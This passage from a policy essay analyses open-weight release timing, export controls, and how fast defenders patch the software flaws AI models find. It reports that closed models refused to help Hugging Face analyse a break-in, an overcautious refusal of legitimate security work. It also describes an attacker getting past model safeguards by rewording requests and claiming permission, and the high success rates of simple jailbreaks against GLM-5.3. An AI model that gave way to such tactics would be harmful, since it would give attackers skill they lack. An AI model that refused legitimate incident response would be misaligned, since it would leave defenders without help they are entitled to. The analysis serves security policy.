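The figure for chips comes from the earlier cost model. Halving the follower's computing power adds ln(2) / ln(g) years to its lag, where g is again the factor by which the cost of a given capability falls each year. That is six months if g is 3.9 and three months if g is 16. This is a one-time increase unless the government keeps tightening the limits or the leader keeps adding chips faster than the follower. The calculation assumes that the follower cannot make up for the lost computing power in other ways, but distillation might let it do so.

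People disagree about whether chip controls have delayed Chinese developers. Lawfare calls the controls a cautionary tale, because China's best models moved closer to the frontier during three years of tightening, and suggests that the restrictions may have sped this up. Just Security doubts that the old chokepoints still determine who leads. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne, credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies have found ways around them. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the gap could have narrowed and still be wider than it would have been without the controls. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and the encryption controls are hard to judge for the same reason.

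If China halted open releases for good, the delay would probably be longer than the estimated three months. Many American and European researchers build on Chinese open-weight models, so they would progress more slowly without new ones. If the Chinese and American governments both stopped open releases above some level of ability, the delay could be much longer, because the remaining developers have far less computing power. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but China's draft automatically approves open releases, and the United States has just withdrawn its only general control on weights.

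Once a model is published, the best remaining target for export controls is the hardware needed to run the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3 as a commercial service. The November rule's limit of about 760 H100s is far higher, so it would not stop a Chinese firm from renting enough machines abroad to run the model. A lower limit could cover more of these services, but it would also burden many more ordinary customers. An attacker who needs only one private copy could still rent a small cluster under another name. Two to nine months later, a model with similar scores on general tests has been able to run on a gaming PC.

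## Preparation time and the dispute over withholding

A delay of a few months protects people only if defenders use it. If a hospital has not fixed its flawed software between the time closed models could first hack and the release of an open-weight model that can, the delay has only postponed the attack.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Because the cost of reproducing a capability keeps falling, she expects attempts to contain it either to fail eventually or to require heavy-handed control of computing. She would rather treat a dangerous new skill in a frontier model as a warning that many others will soon have it, and use the buffer to prepare.

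Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already described what preparation could involve in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability at a given level of spread. People can make harmful use less likely, stop an attempt from doing damage, or limit and repair the damage afterwards. For a hospital facing hackers who use AI, this might mean police work against ransomware gangs, up-to-date software and offline copies of patient records. The team argues that limits on access become less practical as more developers can build the same model, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones, but it doesn't reject them.

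### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a new closed model can find a serious flaw in a popular program, and its developer gives selected defenders access on the first day. In the table, the 30 days to find the flaw and the 30 days to confirm it are assumptions. The other intervals come from real cases.

| Day | Event | Basis for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The closed model is ready and selected defenders get access | As with Claude Mythos Preview |
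| 30 | Defenders find the flaw | Assumption |
| 60 | They confirm it and tell the program's maintainers | Assumption |
| 74 | The maintainers write a fix and add it to the public code | Two weeks, Anthropic's average for serious flaws |
| 93 | Users are offered a new version with the fix | 19 days, the median for a set of Firefox fixes |
| 104 | Nearly all users have installed it | 11 days, when Windows Autopatch forces a restart |
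| 122 to 213 | An open-weight model can find the flaw | The measured cyber lag of four to seven months |

The two-week average comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its access programme for defenders. The other two patching times are from Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. On this schedule, if the lag is four months, users have the fix 18 days before an open-weight model can find the flaw. A seven-month lag extends this margin to 109 days.

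Both patching times are relatively short, though. Firefox updates itself, and Autopatch is a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies. Businesses often take weeks or months to install a fix, and medical devices and factory controllers may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown. If installation took 90 days instead of 11, it would finish on day 183, two months too late if the lag is four months. It would also finish too late if the maintainers used all 90 days that the software industry customarily allows before a flaw's finder makes it public.

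Another problem with the two-week average is that it covers only flaws that somebody has fixed. Finished waits are a poor guide to the lag for the same reason.

### What early access achieved

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, benefited most from early access. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers also credit their own improved methods for directing models and filtering out false alarms. But in November, OpenAI reported 81 more Firefox flaws that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found, with suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown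 Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations had found, though not necessarily fixed, more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard shows that few of the discoveries have led to fixes. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures for reports and patches from that dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

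| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |

People have to check most findings, write the reports and design the fixes. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. By contrast, companies that used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff and didn't need to persuade anyone else to act.

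The 12% figure is somewhat unfair to the maintainers, because many of the reports were new. In early September, Anthropic's ledger listed about 2,300 flaws as reported or fixed, according to Garrity's (2026) *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so more than half of the reports in the November total were probably less than two months old. But even if every patch was for an older report, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of the older reports.

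Outsiders disagree with Anthropic about the results. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck puts the number of fixes at 217, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, and calls the outcome a staggering failure. The ledger is probably out of date, because it gained only 15 fixes between September and November while the dashboard's count rose by 208. VulnCheck itself had found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed.

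Its doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to judge its claims (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic keeps details private so that attackers can't use them before users update, but it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so outsiders can later check that the record hasn't changed.

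Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, two days after the dashboard's update. Maintainers still had about 4,450 reports without a known patch, although some were duplicates or false alarms. Early access had made Firefox and some large companies' products much safer by then, but had done far less for software that depends on volunteers.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

Publishing a fix creates a second deadline, because attackers can study what changed, work out what was wrong, and attack people who haven't updated. Developing an attack this way used to take skilled people a long time. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such attacks took a month or more to develop. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals and companies around the world, came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix.

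In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, the first in under an hour. It did the same for 8 of 21 Windows fixes, at an average cost of about $2,000. Only selected organisations could use the model, so these results were the kind of warning Toner has in mind. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

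By then Mozilla had moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates, but this wasn't fast enough. The GLM-5.3 attacks that Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI reported in October worked on every version of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. A successful attack let the researchers read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page they had made. Each attack cost $1,000 and took the model 12 to 48 hours, and no hosting company blocked the work.

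The $1,000 excludes a lot of preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on all its Firefox research, and about the same amount on Google's Chrome browser without success. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also depended on an unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

For flaws with a public fix, the lag between closed and open models therefore no longer gives defenders any time. They have only the days between when a fix is published and when it is installed. Developers can shorten this gap by keeping security fixes out of public code until release, though that is awkward for projects whose volunteers do all their work in public.

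Fixing many flaws can also leave users who update slowly worse off for a while, because each published fix reveals a flaw to attackers that those users still have. There is little sign of this so far. Of Anthropic's 442 published flaws, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. That could mean most of the flaws are of little use to attackers, or that users installed the fixes in time.

### Who has to wait

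Restricting a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A state intelligence agency might steal the weights, distil the model or buy access through a middleman, but a small hospital probably can't do any of these. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this mathematically, with separate delays for sophisticated attackers and for defenders.

The model gives each group a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute for the restricted model. If a group obtains substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the share still without one after t years is

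e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. An immediate release would have helped only these people at that point, so the restriction holds back a larger share of defenders than of attackers. This happens whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

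That alone doesn't make release the better choice. Opportunistic attackers, who would never steal weights or build their own model, may have no access until someone publishes a model, so they gain the most from a release. A release is also permanent. Commey therefore compares four policies: lasting restriction, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with almost no safeguards.

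Early access gives defenders a real head start only if they install protection before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which selected defenders finish installing protection, λ is the attackers' rate, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. With Commey's values, defenders need just under five months on average (μ = 2.5). A six-month period then gives them about a 60% chance, and even an unlimited one only 72%. Two weeks, the time Z.ai allowed before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, gives 9%.

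With these illustrative values, the best of the four policies is to give defenders early access for 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, partly because 1.72 years is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. When he tried 2,048 combinations of values, open release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, lasting restriction in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values he chose to try, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges of values, lasting restriction was best almost as often as open release with safeguards.

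The calculation needs six quantities that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute
- how long different kinds of defenders take
- how quickly access to a model leads to installed protection
- how many attackers could act only after an open release, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from letting everyone take part
- how often the safeguards on closed models block legitimate security work

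The four-to-seven-month cyber lag measures how long a comparable model takes to become downloadable, so it can't be used as the attackers' delay. A government might have such a model sooner, and a criminal without a server might have to wait longer. Project Glasswing's patching figures help estimate the third quantity, but only for one programme.

The model's structure is also a problem because it treats attackers' and defenders' waits as independent, as Commey acknowledges. In 2026, the usual substitute for a restricted American model was a Chinese open-weight one, which both groups could download on the same day. The outcome then depends on who can put it to use first. Commey finds that, with his other values unchanged, immediate release beats early access only if defenders are quicker.

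### The argument over early release

The clearest example of a defender who needed an open model is Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 in July when closed models refused to analyse a break-in at the company. Running the model on its own hardware also kept the evidence on its own systems. The company recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own machines for work that hosted models refuse.

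A supporter of restriction could answer that defenders can get the access they need without public weights. Anthropic already lifts some safeguards for security professionals it has verified, and Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified incident responders, or private copies for critical infrastructure operators. But these arrangements help only people whom the provider has approved in time, whereas Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 immediately without anyone's approval.

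Depending on one provider is also risky. The American order of June 2026 cut off even Mythos 5's vetted users, while a company with a downloaded model would have kept its access. A developer that withholds a model keeps its subscription income and its hold on customers whether or not the delay makes anyone safer, so its opinion about how long to wait is not very reliable. Companies that publish weights to win users are not very reliable judges either, because misuse harms other people.

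Open models also let outsiders assess upcoming capabilities. Epoch AI could test GLM-5.3 without an invitation, and its work led Mozilla to fix a flaw. This is a good argument for publishing a model once something equally dangerous is already available. It is less convincing for the first model with a new capability, because selected researchers could study that model without a public release.

The strongest case for delay concerns unskilled attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave the models vague instructions, and they supplied most of the technical skill. He was so careless that he edited his CV, with his full name on it, on a server he was using for the attacks. A stronger model that anyone could download would presumably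 let more people like him cause more damage.

Uren draws a different lesson from the case, since the man was using closed models. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past these flags by rewording the requests and insisting he had permission. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their systems. Newer safeguards may be better. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, though, and a patient attacker may try methods they didn't.

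Securing systems also takes time, which is the main reason to delay a release. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws while few people outside Project Glasswing had a model as good as Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicts that easier discovery will favour defenders in the long run, because attackers have relied on flaws that took experts months to find. If so, a delay needs to cover only the transition. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn agrees that models can now help find and fix flaws across the industry, but thinks that getting the fixes installed is the hard part and that time is running out.

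Critics of delay can point out that the feared disaster hasn't happened. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3*. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but a month is short, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hackers were interested in the GLM models. Axios had reported in June that they were discussing on Russian-language forums how easily GLM-5.2's safeguards could be removed.

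When a model is clearly better at hacking than anything downloadable, a short delay with early access for defenders seems worthwhile, provided maintainers of important software get that access and are paid for the extra work. Commey suggests tying the delay to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered, instead of a fixed date. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short to reach most of those milestones. A year's delay would be pointless if another company published an equivalent model after five months.

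### When protection takes years

Biological defences take much longer to put in place than software updates. Regulators authorised the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, and people in many poor countries waited much longer for a dose. Better ventilation in public buildings, stockpiles of good masks and laws that make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA can each take years.

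A lag of a few months covers very little of the time defenders need to prepare. Commey considers a case where, on average, protection takes two years and attackers find a substitute in three months. In that case, defenders have an 11% chance of finishing first, however long the early-access period lasts. If restrictions extended the attackers' average wait to two years, the chance would rise to 50%.

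Withholding seems useful in biology. An outbreak can spread far beyond its first victims, so releasing a dangerous model too early could do much more harm than it would in hacking. Defenders would also lose less by waiting, because a stock of masks works just as well without a capable model, while a software company needs one to find the flaws in its code. Vaccine researchers do benefit from capable models, but developers can leave the most dangerous material out of the training data and still publish the weights. Doing so weakens some useful abilities.

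For the same reason, governments can start preparing before a frontier model shows a dangerous biological skill. Toner's buffer begins when the skill first appears, which may be too late for defences that take years to build. The evidence on the lag in biology is also too thin to tell how long that buffer would be.
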